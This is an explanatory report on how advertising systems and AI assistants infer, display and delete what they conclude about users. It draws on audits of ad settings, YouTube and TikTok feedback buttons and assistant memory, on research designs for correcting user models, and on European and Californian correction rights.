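Participants rated 77% of the inferences from their chats a 4 or 5 for accuracy. In Bashir and colleagues' advertising study, people gave a 4 or 5 to only 27% of the interests in their profiles, but they were rating their interest, not the profile's accuracy. People can give a low interest rating to an accurate record, as with the Facebook Messenger label, so the two figures don't show that assistants are nearly three times as accurate as advertising profiles.

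The studies also differed in how they selected what to rate. Bashir and colleagues picked interests at random. In the ChatGPT study, people chose half of the inferences themselves, and the tool picked the rest because they were sensitive. If people tend to choose statements that describe them well, that alone could raise the measured accuracy. For example, if 94% of the inferences people chose were accurate and 60% of the tool's picks were, the average would be 77%. Nobody rated the remaining 97% of the inferences, and we could learn little about them from either figure.

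The wording of the inferences may also have raised their accuracy ratings. "May feel work pressure while sick" is easy to agree with because it is hedged with "may" and most people have felt that way. An advertising label such as "Air travel" has no such hedge. Neither study asked people to rate a stranger's entries, so neither figure has a base rate. If participants had also called 60% of a stranger's inferences accurate, the lift would be only about 1.3 (77 ÷ 60).

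The other 77%, from the study of saved memories, is the share of notes that a language model judged to restate or paraphrase the user's history. Its match with the users' 77.2% is a coincidence.

Venkatadri and colleagues' study of data brokers is a fairer comparison, because it also asked people how accurate individual labels were. Its volunteers called about 40% of the labels "not at all accurate", while the ChatGPT users disagreed, strongly or mildly, with 15.8% of the inferences. The samples and the selection still differ, so the size of the gap means little. But assistants are probably somewhat more accurate than brokers, since people tell them so much directly.

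The ChatGPT users could also see the messages behind each inference, which may have persuaded them to accept some doubtful ones. Seeing the messages let them work out why an inference was wrong, for instance by finding the job description they had pasted. The volunteers who rejected a broker's label had no record of its source, so they couldn't tell how the broker had arrived at it.

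## Audits of what users can see and delete

Users have to see a wrong conclusion before they can correct it. Advertising companies and makers of AI assistants offer pages where users can do both. Researchers have tested whether these pages show everything that affects the user and whether changing or deleting an entry has any effect.

### What ad preference managers showed

In summer 2017, Bashir and colleagues looked for ad preference managers on the websites of dozens of leading online advertising companies. Most companies had none, and several had pages that didn't work. The table shows what users could do on the four working pages around May 2018.

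| Company | What the page showed | What a user could change |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Topics the user liked and topics the user didn't like | Add or remove topics in either list |
| Facebook | Interests, each with a short explanation, and advertisers the user had dealt with | Remove interests and block advertisers |
| BlueKai | Interests and personal details, many of them from other companies | Nothing, except by opting out |
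| eXelate | Mostly broad interests | Remove interests |

BlueKai had the most specific entries of the four but didn't let users change any of them. Someone wrongly listed as rich could opt out of BlueKai's system but couldn't fix the entry.

BlueKai and eXelate looked up each profile by the cookie in the browser, so one person could see different profiles on a phone and a laptop. If that person cleared the cookies, the company's page could no longer show the old profile, but the company might still have it. These pages also don't help people who haven't heard of them, such as the three-quarters of Facebook users in Pew's survey who didn't know about their list.

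### Ads without a matching interest

An ad settings page can leave out something that affects the ads a user sees. In *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2014) tested Google's ad settings page with AdFisher, a program that runs many automated browsers at once. In May 2014, they started 1,000 browsers with empty profiles and randomly chose 500 to visit 100 websites about substance abuse while the others waited. All the browsers then collected Google's ads from the Times of India website.

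About one in six ads shown to the first group was for Watershed, a drug and alcohol rehabilitation center. The second group saw none of these ads. Yet Google's settings page listed no interests for any of the 1,000 browsers.

To test whether the difference was due to chance, the researchers trained a classifier on the ads from most of the browsers and had it predict which group the rest belonged to. It was right 81% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. When they shuffled the group labels, they almost never got a result this good. They repeated the experiment three times in July with small changes, such as collecting the ads from the Guardian, and the rehab ads appeared each time.

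Datta and colleagues think the rehab ads were probably remarketing, a common practice in which advertisers pay to reach people who have visited their site. Watershed's own site was among the 100 that the browsers visited, but the researchers couldn't confirm the explanation from outside Google. Remarketing would explain why the settings page listed no interest, since Google wouldn't have needed to conclude that anyone had a drug problem. But a father whose daughter had researched addiction for school on his computer would still see the rehab ads and find nothing in his settings to remove.

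In a similar test with websites about disability, the settings page did change, but none of the new interests directly concerned disability. Ads headed "Mobility Lifter" and "Standing Wheelchairs" appeared 1,076 times in the browsers that had visited these sites and never in the others. Tests with websites about infertility, mental disorders and adult content were inconclusive.

### Removing an interest from Google's page

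Datta and colleagues also tested whether editing the page changed the ads. They had browsers visit a dating website until Google listed an interest in dating, then removed the interest from half of them. An ad headed "Are You Single?" appeared 2,433 times in the browsers that kept the interest and 78 times in the others.

A smaller test in July counted all ads that contained the words "dating", "romance" or "relationship". They made up 11.0% of ads (109 of 994) in browsers that kept the interest and 3.6% (34 of 952) in browsers without it, so removing the interest cut their share by about two-thirds. The result was only just statistically significant, and another test that month found no clear difference. Tests with an interest in weight loss were also inconclusive.

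These experiments show that Google's page had some effect, at least for dating. They don't show that Google deleted anything, because a company can stop using an interest to choose ads and still keep a record of it.

An edit can also have effects that the user doesn't expect. In another experiment, the researchers set the gender on the page to male in half of the browsers and female in the other half, then had them all visit job websites. Ads for a service that coached people for jobs paying over $200,000 appeared 1,852 times in the browsers set to male and 318 times in those set to female. A woman whom Google had mistaken for a man might have lost most of these ads by correcting the mistake. The researchers couldn't tell whether Google, the advertiser or both had caused the difference. By July, the ads had almost disappeared, and the remaining 48 all appeared in browsers set to male.

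### Feedback buttons on YouTube

Video services also let users object to a single recommendation. *Meager and inadequate*, published in 2022 by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, describes an experiment on whether this works. Mozilla's browser extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube videos and randomly assigned each volunteer to one of several groups. In four groups, pressing the button sent one of YouTube's own feedback signals, such as a dislike, while in a control group it sent nothing.

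Unwanted videos tend to become less common over time anyway, so without the control group, the researchers might have credited the buttons with this decline.

Mozilla paired each video that a volunteer had rejected with every video YouTube recommended to that person afterwards. Research assistants reviewed about 40,000 pairs and marked a recommendation as bad if it was too similar to the rejected video. The effect of a button is then:

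share prevented = 1 − (bad recommendation rate with the button ÷ rate in the control group)

The table gives the results from Mozilla's *Does this button work?*, a summary of the study, which had 22,722 participants.

| Signal sent to YouTube | Bad recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

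Even with the most effective button, 57 of every 100 unwanted recommendations would still have appeared. "Don't recommend channel" worked better at keeping out the rejected channel itself. Videos from that channel made up about 0.4% of later recommendations in the control group and 0.1% in the group that sent this signal. Some volunteers may have gone back to a channel they had rejected, but Mozilla doubts that this explains all the remaining cases.

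Bad recommendations were fairly rare even in the control group, at about 2.3% of all pairs, according to a model that Mozilla trained to judge similarity. But each new recommendation forms a pair with every video the person has rejected, so someone who had rejected 20 videos would see bad recommendations more often than that figure suggests.

YouTube objected to how Mozilla measured success. A spokeswoman said its controls don't filter out entire topics or viewpoints, because that could create echo chambers, the Washington Examiner reported in *YouTube ‘dislike’ button rarely shifts recommendations, study finds*. The objection is fair for "Dislike", since a person can dislike one cookery video and still want others. It is less convincing for "Don't recommend channel", which has a clear meaning and sometimes failed.

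The extra button in Mozilla's extension also let people object with one click instead of at least two. People who saw it gave feedback about 80 times per 1,000 videos, compared with 37 times for people who didn't. This difference wasn't statistically significant because a few people used the buttons constantly. When Mozilla left out everyone who gave feedback more than 50 times, the rates fell to 50 and 23 per 1,000 videos, and the difference became significant. Excluding people based on the outcome being measured can bias the result, but the ratio was about the same either way.

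### A newer test on TikTok

Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, tested TikTok with automated accounts. They first had an account watch videos about cooking, fitness or sports betting to simulate an interest in that subject. They then copied its viewing history to several new accounts, which therefore started with the same past and differed only in what they did next.

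In a first test, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them and 16% for accounts that skipped them. For accounts that pressed "Not Interested" on every cooking video, the share fell to 4.75%, which wasn't significantly different from the share for accounts without an interest in cooking.

The researchers then ran the full experiment five times for each subject. "Not Interested" worked better than skipping in 10 of the 15 runs, and the two worked about equally well in the other five. In the last stage, some accounts began watching videos on the unwanted subject again. The subject became significantly more common again in 5 of the 15 runs for accounts that had used the button, and in 11 of 15 for accounts that had only skipped videos.

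A user may want cooking videos to return, since people change their minds. Someone trying to give up gambling might prefer that the button keep blocking gambling videos even after they watch one in a moment of weakness. TikTok cannot distinguish these cases by viewing behavior alone.

"Not Interested" seems far more effective on TikTok than on YouTube, but the tests were very different. Kaplan and colleagues used accounts that had only one interest and pressed the button on every video about it. Mozilla's volunteers had their own viewing histories and pressed the button when they chose to. TikTok's button is hard to find, because users have to open the "Share" menu or hold a finger on the video.

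Neither study had access to the user model. A drop in cooking videos shows that the feedback affected the feed, but TikTok may still have a record that the user once liked cooking.

### Testing the memory of five assistants

Researchers can ask an assistant what it remembers. Jarin and colleagues did this in June and July 2026, using free accounts on ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion app Replika. They invented two users and gave each one values for 83 attributes, including diet, job, credit score and medical history. The users revealed these facts over about 13 conversations while asking for help with ordinary tasks, such as writing an email, and never asked the assistant to remember anything.

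A right answer is evidence of memory only if the assistant couldn't easily have guessed it. If a user's favorite food is pizza, an assistant with no memory of the user might still say "pizza" because many people like it. The researchers therefore chose unusual values, such as a rare blood type, and unusual combinations, such as a young adult with a rare chronic illness. They also avoided obvious patterns in card and ID numbers. If a value is true of one person in 1,000, an assistant that guessed values in proportion to how common they are would guess it correctly about once in 1,000 tries.

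To check that the values were unusual, the researchers measured how unlikely they were according to GPT-2, an older language model. This works well for names and illnesses, but less well for attributes with few possible values, such as gender or marital status, which are easy to guess whatever value the researchers choose. They could have measured lucky guesses by asking the same questions in an account that had never received the facts, but they don't report doing so.

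### More in memory than on the page

Jarin and colleagues compared three ways to find out what an assistant has stored about a user. They opened the memory page, asked the assistant "What do you remember about me?", and asked separately about each attribute, such as the user's blood type. They had already deleted the old conversations, so the assistant was supposed to have only its separate memory left. The table gives the share of the 83 attributes that each method revealed.

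| Assistant | Memory page | General question | Direct questions | Direct questions minus page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 39.8% | 31.3% | 71.1% | 31.3 points |
| Copilot | 0% | 18.1% | 34.9% | 34.9 points |
| Gemini | 0% | 16.9% | 30.1% | 30.1 points |
| Replika | 38.6% | 42.2% | 48.2% | 9.6 points |
| Claude | 25.3% | 6.0% | 25.3% | 0 points |

The memory pages showed about 21% of the attributes. Direct questions revealed about 21 percentage points more on average, or roughly twice as much. Gemini and Copilot, which showed nothing on a memory page, account for more than half of the average gap.

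Claude's page was incomplete despite its gap of zero. The page and the direct questions each revealed 21 attributes, but the three methods together revealed 26, so five attributes that came up in Claude's answers were missing from the page.

The researchers repeated their questions, and an attribute seems to have counted as stored if the assistant revealed it even once. ChatGPT revealed 71.1% of the attributes by this measure, but only 35.0% of its answers to direct questions gave the right value. A user who asked once and got "I don't know" could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the attribute wasn't stored. Repeating the questions also gives lucky guesses more chances to count.

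OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to save sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asks. But in the audit, the three methods together found 91% of the health attributes in ChatGPT's memory, although the invented users had never asked it to save them. KIberblick's *Studie* (2026) reports that 35% of the real users who donated their ChatGPT histories to Dash and colleagues had health information in memory.

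### What remained after deletion

The researchers then deleted everything they could through the assistants' settings, waited 48 hours and asked the direct questions again. The table shows how often the assistants gave the right value after only the conversations were deleted and after full deletion.

| Assistant | Conversations deleted | Conversations and memories deleted |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0% | 26.7% |
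| Copilot | 24.8% | 23.8% |
| Replika | about 26% | 13.4% |
| Claude | 10.1% | 0.6% |
| Gemini | 10.3% | 0% |

Deletion worked almost perfectly against direct questions for Claude and Gemini. It halved Replika's figure and changed ChatGPT's much less. With adversarial methods, the researchers recovered at least some deleted facts from all five assistants.

Deleting Copilot's memories seems to have changed almost nothing in the first set of accounts, but in a second set, trained with different conversations, only 1.9% of the answers were right after deletion. The high share of right answers in the first set could come from a fault in a few accounts or a change to the product between tests.

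Lucky guesses are unlikely to explain all the results. ChatGPT still revealed facts such as ulcerative colitis, drug use and the approval of a work visa, which an assistant with no memory of the user would have little reason to name. Claude and Gemini almost never gave the right value when asked the same kinds of questions.

Slow deletion is a better explanation. OpenAI says that memory changes can take time to spread through its systems, and that it may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging. ChatGPT may not be able to use those logs in a reply, but 48 hours may have been too short a wait. The researchers could test this by asking the same questions again after a month.

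The deletion may also have been incomplete. The researchers deleted the ChatGPT conversations and everything under "saved memories", but OpenAI also mentions the memory summary, archived chats, uploaded files and connected apps in its instructions. If a test account had the newer type of memory, deleting the saved memories may not have cleared its summary. A user who did the same could wrongly believe that the facts were gone.

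### How far the audit's results apply

The audit used only two invented users, so it can't show how much the results vary between people. A single faulty account could also change an average a lot. The researchers didn't test paid accounts, which may have different memory features.

Some of the products changed during or soon after the study. It dropped Meta AI and Perplexity because they removed their memory features partway through. OpenAI began introducing a new memory system for ChatGPT around the time the tests started. In OpenAI's internal evaluations, the new system's score for staying accurate over time rose from 52.2% to 75.1%, according to Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory*. Anthropic changed how Claude's memory works in August, after the tests had ended, so Claude's good results may not apply to the current version. Jarin and colleagues don't report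 a response from any of the five companies.

The audit used facts that users had stated, so it measures whether people can see and delete what they told an assistant. It can't show whether the assistant's own conclusions about them are right. Wrong conclusions may be even harder to find. The researchers had a list of 83 attributes to ask about, but a real user has no list of what an assistant has concluded. The woman who planned a trip to Lisbon might ask ChatGPT whether it remembers her mother's bad knee, but she probably wouldn't think to ask whether it remembers that she herself needs step-free routes.

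Even if the woman did ask, and ChatGPT told her that she prefers gentle itineraries, she might not know whether the answer came from a stored note or was a guess. Jarin and colleagues could recognize a memory because they had invented an unlikely value.

### Controls in four assistants

The table lists the main memory controls in the four general-purpose assistants. The ChatGPT column is based on OpenAI's help page from late October 2026, which still describes the current controls. The other columns rely mainly on the settings that Jarin and colleagues used in June and July, and some menus may have changed since then. Google's advice to correct Gemini in a chat dates from January. A dash means these sources don't describe the control, though the product may still have it.

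| Control | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini | Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| View | Memory summary or list of saved memories | Memory page in settings | No stored facts visible in the audit | Memory page in settings |
| Edit | Correct the summary, or tell ChatGPT in a chat | – | Tell Gemini in a chat | – |
| Delete | Memories and chats, separately | Memories and chats, separately | Chats, through the activity page | Memories and chats, separately |
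| See what shaped a reply | "Sources" below some replies | – | – | – |
| Switch off | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the audit, Google's instructions mentioned a way to delete Gemini's memories separately, but the option wasn't available in the test accounts, so the researchers deleted the whole activity history instead. This worked well when tested with direct questions, but a user who wants to remove one wrong conclusion may not want to lose every conversation.

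ChatGPT's "Sources" feature can show which past chat, saved memory, file or email contributed to a reply, a form of provenance that advertising labels usually lack. The user can then open the source, mark it as irrelevant or, in some cases, correct or delete it. But OpenAI warns that Sources may not show everything that affected a reply, so memory may have played a part even when the list is empty.

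Several of ChatGPT's controls do less than their names might suggest. "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring something up but doesn't delete the source. "Delete and turn off memory" deletes what the summary shows but leaves past chats, and ChatGPT can create new memories from them if the user turns memory back on. Disconnecting Gmail stops future access but doesn't remove conversations that already used an email. Even with memory off, OpenAI may use limited context in rare, high-risk situations for safety reasons.

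A temporary chat doesn't add to memory unless the user saves it, but it can still draw on existing memories. To prevent this, the user has to choose "Unpersonalized" before the conversation starts.

Suppose the woman notices that ChatGPT keeps recommending step-free routes. If Sources appears below a reply, she may be able to use it to find the incorrect note and correct or delete it. But the conversation about her mother's trip would still be in her history, and ChatGPT could draw the same wrong conclusion from it again. To remove the memory completely under OpenAI's instructions, she would also have to delete that chat, including the itinerary, and any other source that contains the information.

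## Designs and legal rights for correcting a user model

In 2026, researchers published many designs, mostly prototypes, for correcting a user model more precisely than by deleting a whole chat. Privacy laws in Europe and California also give people some power to make a company correct what it has concluded about them.

### What a correction has to change

Suppose a man buys jasmine tea as a birthday present for his sister and asks his AI assistant to write the card. The assistant stores "User likes jasmine tea". Overnight, a background process rewrites his profile to describe him as a tea drinker. A week later he asks for a weekend plan and the assistant suggests three tea rooms, so he tells it that he can't stand tea.

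The assistant first has to change the stored conclusion, for example to "User bought jasmine tea for his sister". It could delete the note instead, but would lose a useful gift idea for her next birthday.

The system also has to correct everything it inferred from the note. If "tea drinker" stays in the profile, the next weekend plan may include tea rooms again.

Finally, it has to avoid drawing the same conclusion again from the request for the card, which remains in the man's history. A rule never to conclude that he likes tea would prevent this, but it would be wrong if he started drinking tea next year. A safer method would be to attach the correction to the evidence, by recording that this purchase was for his sister and doesn't indicate his own taste.

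### Links from a conclusion to its source

A provenance link lets a user open the message behind a conclusion, as in the inference viewer that Monteiro and colleagues built. *REMORA* (2026), a design for a voice assistant, keeps the speaker's exact words alongside each summary and shows them when the user asks what a memory is based on. But according to *Agent Zero Memory* (2026), the memory program Mem0 loses a memory's provenance when updating it, and another program, Memobase, deletes the sources.

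Kwon (2026), in *Reclaim Evaluation*, tested what happens when a memory contains a conclusion but not its source. In one example, someone buys 7 notebooks at $4 each and 9 pens at $2 each, for a total of $46. The model is led to believe that the pens cost $27 in total, so it calculates $55. Later it learns where the mistake was but not the right answer. If its memory contains only "the total is $55", it can't work out the correct total. Four of the eight models tended to repeat the wrong number, though they would have declined to answer with an empty memory. When a prompt told the memory software to keep the list of items instead, models recovered the right answer in 49% to 88% of cases, and in every case when a leading model wrote the memory.

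When a man tells his assistant that he can't stand tea, he gives it the right answer, so it doesn't need to recalculate anything. The source of the assistant's conclusion matters more when he can see that the conclusion is wrong but not what should replace it, as with a score or a summary of many messages. However, keeping sources requires the company to store more of the user's private words.

### Reaching the conclusions built on a mistake

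In *MemShift*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated noticing that a conclusion needs to change from working out its new value. They invented a year of emails, calendars and other records for each of 40 people. For example, an assistant might store a list of someone's "important contacts", defined as people with whom they had a certain number of one-off meetings in a recent period. The researchers then changed the records or the definition.

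Let m be the share of changes the memory misses, r the share of recalculated values that are right, and a the share of right answers among the values it didn't recalculate. Then:

share of changed values answered correctly = (1 − m) × r + m × a

After a definition changed, a memory that missed every change gave the right value 7.5% of the time. One that noticed nearly every change was right 6.7% of the time, because the language model kept getting the new value wrong. The four open models in the study recalculated at most 25% of such values correctly, while exact calculation got at least 91% right. Having the model write a small program to do the counting closed most of the gap. A simple description such as "tea drinker" is easier to update than a count of meetings, but an assistant can still fail to notice the change or get the update wrong.

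*PACMI* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that follows links between memories to find what else a new fact affects. In a test of 300 questions, the system made 3 errors, compared with 11 when the researchers switched off this feature. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and the researchers had supplied the links by hand, which a real assistant would have to record itself.

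Following every link can also remove too much. The man's profile might record that he enjoys hot drinks, partly because of the tea and partly because he once wrote that he loves coffee. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes a check for such independent support, which would keep the conclusion about hot drinks.

Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, tested a method for removing everything that a deleted message might have influenced. They planted secrets, such as a door code, in conversations and then deleted the messages. An attacker who obtained all the stored files could still recover 70 of 71 secrets. When the researchers made only the original messages unreadable, the attacker could still recover 67, because the language model had copied those secrets into its own notes. When they also made unreadable every note written with the message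 in view, as their method does, the attacker recovered none.

The method often destroys notes that merely happened to be written while the message was in view. If a note draws on f messages and the user deletes a random share p of all messages, its chance of surviving is about:

(1 − p)^f

When a user deletes 1% of messages, a note based on four messages has a 96% chance of surviving (0.99⁴), but a summary of 100 messages has only a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰). In the experiment, deleting 1% of messages erased 3.8% of the notes based on short passages and 73% of those based on whole sessions and earlier summaries. The assistant can rewrite the lost notes from the remaining messages, but this requires running the language model again.

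*Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?* (2026) tested deletion by comparing a memory edited to remove a fact with one that had never contained it. Answers based on the two memories were exactly the same in 77 of 96 cases.

### Marks for guesses, confidence, scope and time

Other designs label each entry. *Reglos* (2026) records whether an entry is the user's own belief, an objective fact or something the assistant said, which could prevent an assistant's suggestion from being recorded as the user's preference. *Structured Belief State and the First Precision-Aware Benchmark for LLM Memory Retrieval* (2026) marks how well established each belief is and leaves tentative ones out of its general summary of the user. Such a mark might have kept "tea drinker" out of the man's profile.

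A confidence score is more precise, but it is useful only if it is accurate. For example, about 70% of the conclusions scored at 70% should be true. *Belief Memory* (2026) stores several possible conclusions with a probability for each. In a text-based game of household tasks, keeping only the most likely one cut the success rate from 59.9% to 28.7%. This supports keeping alternatives, but results from a game can't show whether an assistant's probabilities about people are accurate.

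Scope limits where an entry applies. *EvoMemState* (2026) has four levels of scope: everywhere, one area of life, one task, or one situation. The tea would apply only to the situation "sister's birthday", and a peanut allergy would apply everywhere.

An expiry date prompts the system to drop or recheck an entry after a certain time, which can help even when no new information arrives. In one part of Xu and colleagues' test, 72 of 1,168 changed values had changed only because time had passed, for example when a task became overdue. *Reglos* stores both when a fact holds and when the system learned it. Choosing an expiry date is difficult because a plan to visit York may expire on Sunday, but an allergy may last for life. If the date is too early, users have to repeat themselves.

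Checking all 411 inferences that Monteiro and colleagues' tool drew about the average participant would take more than an hour, at ten seconds each. An assistant could instead check a guess just before acting on it by asking, for example, "Is the tea for you?"

### HabitusMem and preferences that no longer apply

Lu, Guo and colleagues combined several of these labels in *HabitusMem* (November 2026). They trained a language model to write each memory as a claim with its evidence, scope and status (active, superseded by a newer preference, or retracted at the user's request). A second model uses these records to answer the user.

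To test the labels, the researchers wrote short histories on ten topics and asked four-option multiple-choice questions. They also tested notes without labels. The table shows how many of ten answers were right in the harder cases.

| Case | Labels, Qwen | Labels, DeepSeek | Plain notes, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user replaced the preference with another | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| The user asked the assistant to forget it | 1 | 2 | 0 |
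| It applies only with a partner, and the user is alone | 10 | 2 | 7 |
| The user bought the item as a gift | 0 | 1 | 0 |

On retracted preferences, the answering models did no better than random guessing, which would give two or three right answers. They used the preferences even though the records they had marked the retraction in all ten cases. DeepSeek also ignored most of the limits on scope, while Qwen followed them every time.

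The gift results look worse than they are. In one history, the user says they have got into jasmine tea and later buys some for a sister. When the user then asks what to buy for themselves, the answer key marks jasmine tea as wrong, although the first remark makes it a reasonable suggestion. All ten records correctly stated that the item was a gift for the user's sister.

Each case had only ten questions, so small differences mean little. Even if labels had no effect, a gap as large as the one between Qwen's 10 and 7 would occur about one time in five. On a separate test of 5,000 questions, the labels raised the share of correct answers from 52.4% to 53.7% with Qwen and from 46.5% to 48.4% with DeepSeek.

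In one case, a user asked the assistant to forget their love of modernist architecture, then asked for buildings to study for a renovation. Three of the four possible answers brought up the old preference in different words, and the assistant chose the fourth. It could recognize the preference in those answers because the preference was still in its record. An assistant that has to avoid a subject may need to keep the very fact the user asked it to forget, and anyone who opens the memory page could read that fact. *Reglos* also keeps requests to forget as standing rules.

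*HabitusMem* regenerates its records from the history whenever the history or the request changes, so a correction lasts only if the model's input includes it each time. In the 5,000-question test, the software read only the first 32,000 characters of a history, so it would have missed any correction after that point, and the old conclusion could have returned. Generating the records also took about 17 seconds per request on one graphics processor.

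### A dashboard of a chatbot's guesses

All these designs correct written memories, but a language model can also infer things about the user during a conversation without writing them down. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, built an early tool for seeing and changing these inferences. They trained probes to estimate a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the internal numbers of Llama 2, an open model from 2023. A panel beside the chat showed the estimates, and users could click an arrow to change them.

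Changing the chatbot's estimates of users affected its answers. One participant asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives, but when he set his status to "low", the chatbot planned an eight-day trip. A woman found that she got better answers when she set her gender to male. For users like her, correcting the estimate could make the answers worse, much as a woman who corrected her gender on Google's ad page could once have seen fewer ads for well-paid jobs.

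Nineteen people tried the dashboard. After six messages, its estimates of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. Over the whole conversation, they were right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). But all the participants had at least a college degree, nearly all were in the "adult" age group of 18 to 64, and 11 of the 19 were women. If everyone was under 65, guessing "adult woman with a college education" every time would have been right more often than the dashboard:

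(100% + 100% + 58%) ÷ 3 = 86%

The 78% is therefore no evidence that the dashboard could tell these people apart.

Garg (2026) also questioned the probes in *How High Is 0.6?*. He trained simple programs to predict the same attributes from the wording of the researchers' test conversations, without using a chatbot's internal numbers.

| Attribute | Probe of internal numbers | Wording alone |
|---|---|---|
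| Age | 98% | 98% |
| Gender | 94% | 92% |
| Education | 96% | 97% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 96% |

The probes' high scores therefore don't show that the chatbot inferred anything beyond what the wording revealed. Still, using the controls to change the internal numbers did change its answers. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) extended the approach to 13 attributes in three newer open models. The memory controls in ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot work on stored text and past chats, not on these internal estimates.

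Participants in the dashboard study liked the controls, but five said they were uncomfortable seeing the chatbot's guesses about them. One said a poorer person might not enjoy having to set their own status to "low". An always-visible panel would also show these guesses to a colleague looking at the same screen. Hiding sensitive entries until the user clicks on them would reduce that risk, though users might then overlook mistakes.

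### The right to correction in Europe

Under Article 16 of the GDPR, people can require a company to correct inaccurate personal data about them "without undue delay". They can also have incomplete data completed, for instance by adding a statement, according to the Spanish tax agency's page *Right to rectification*.

These rights extend to conclusions. PANELFIT's *Fairness with respect to data subjects' rights* explains that inferred data count as personal data whether or not they are accurate. But the right to take data to another service doesn't cover them, so someone who changes assistants can't insist on transferring the old one's conclusions. The Article 29 Working Party, then the EU's privacy advisory body, applied the right to correction to both the data used to build a profile and the profile itself in its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017).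 The man could therefore challenge "tea drinker" even if the record of his purchase is accurate.

Article 19 of the GDPR requires a company to pass a correction on to everyone it gave the data to, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The company could still assign a corrected label again, but under Article 21, people can object to profiling for direct marketing, and the company then has to stop using their data for that purpose.

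In March 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Deldits* that Article 16 of the GDPR required Hungary's asylum authority to correct a transgender man's recorded gender if it was inaccurate, and that the authority couldn't demand proof of surgery. The case concerned an official register, but Article 16 also covers a company's record of someone's gender.

The other case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, concerned explanation rather than correction. A phone company had refused a woman a contract because of an automated credit assessment. An Austrian court ordered the credit company to give her meaningful information about the logic behind it, and a dispute over enforcing that order reached the EU court, according to the Advocate General's opinion, available on the legal database BAILII. In February 2025, the court ruled that people in her position have a right to an intelligible explanation, not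 just a complicated formula, of how the company used their data to reach the result. If the company claims a trade secret, it has to show the information to a court or regulator, which decides what the person may see. This right applies only to automated decisions with serious effects, so it wouldn't help someone who gets too many recommendations for tea rooms.

### Can a probability be inaccurate?

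A company might answer the man's complaint by arguing that it recorded only a 70% chance that he likes tea. That number can be correct even though he can't stand tea. The Working Party accepts this kind of argument in its guidelines. In its example, a doctor's computer puts a patient in a group with a high risk of heart disease. Even if he never becomes ill, the classification isn't necessarily inaccurate, because it only states a probability. But the patient can add a statement, perhaps with results from a better test.

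The argument is weaker when a company drops the probability and stores "likes jasmine tea" as a fact. It fails if the calculation used false data, such as a purchase someone else made. Otherwise, a right to correct inaccurate data does little against a guess that nobody can verify.

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt (2019) proposed a different test in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*. They argued that European law focuses too much on the data that go into a profile and too little on the conclusions that come out. For high-risk inferences, meaning those that invade privacy or damage a reputation, or that are hard to verify but used for important decisions, a company would have to explain in advance:

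- why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference;
- why the inference is acceptable and relevant to the purpose;
- whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable.

People could then challenge an unreasonable inference without having to prove it false. "Possible ongoing health problem", based on two messages about sick leave, might be judged unreasonable if an insurer used it, even if the user really was ill. The taste for tea would probably not be serious enough to challenge this way. Regulators would have to decide what is reasonable in each field, and companies would have to document many more of their methods. The proposal hasn't become a general right in EU law. The 2025 ruling on credit assessments gives people part of the explanation the proposal calls for, but after the decision rather than before it.

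### California's rules

California's privacy law explicitly defines personal information to include inferences that a company draws to build a profile of someone's preferences, characteristics or behavior. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that people can ask to see these inferences even when the company made them itself, though it doesn't have to reveal trade secrets such as its algorithm. The definition doesn't cover inferences that aren't used for a profile, such as a full postal code worked out to deliver a parcel.

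Since January 2023, Californians have had a right to correct inaccurate personal information. A company that receives a correction request considers all the circumstances, including whether the information is objective or subjective, so a guess may be harder to get corrected than an address. If the company got the information from someone else and has no documents to support it, the person's word may be enough. The company may delete the information instead of correcting it if that doesn't harm the person. Under the regulations, it also matters whether the company made sure the correction would last, for example by preventing a data broker's next delivery from overwriting it.

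California has a stronger remedy for data brokers. Since January 2026, residents have been able to use a state website to send one deletion request to every registered broker, and brokers have had to act on these requests since August. At least every 45 days, brokers must check for new requests and delete any new data they have acquired about people who already made one. Inferences count as personal information, so this should cover a broker's guesses too. However, a broker has to keep some identifying information about a person to recognize them after deleting their data. The law also doesn't cover data that a company collects directly from its customers, so the man couldn't use it to remove the note about tea from his assistant.
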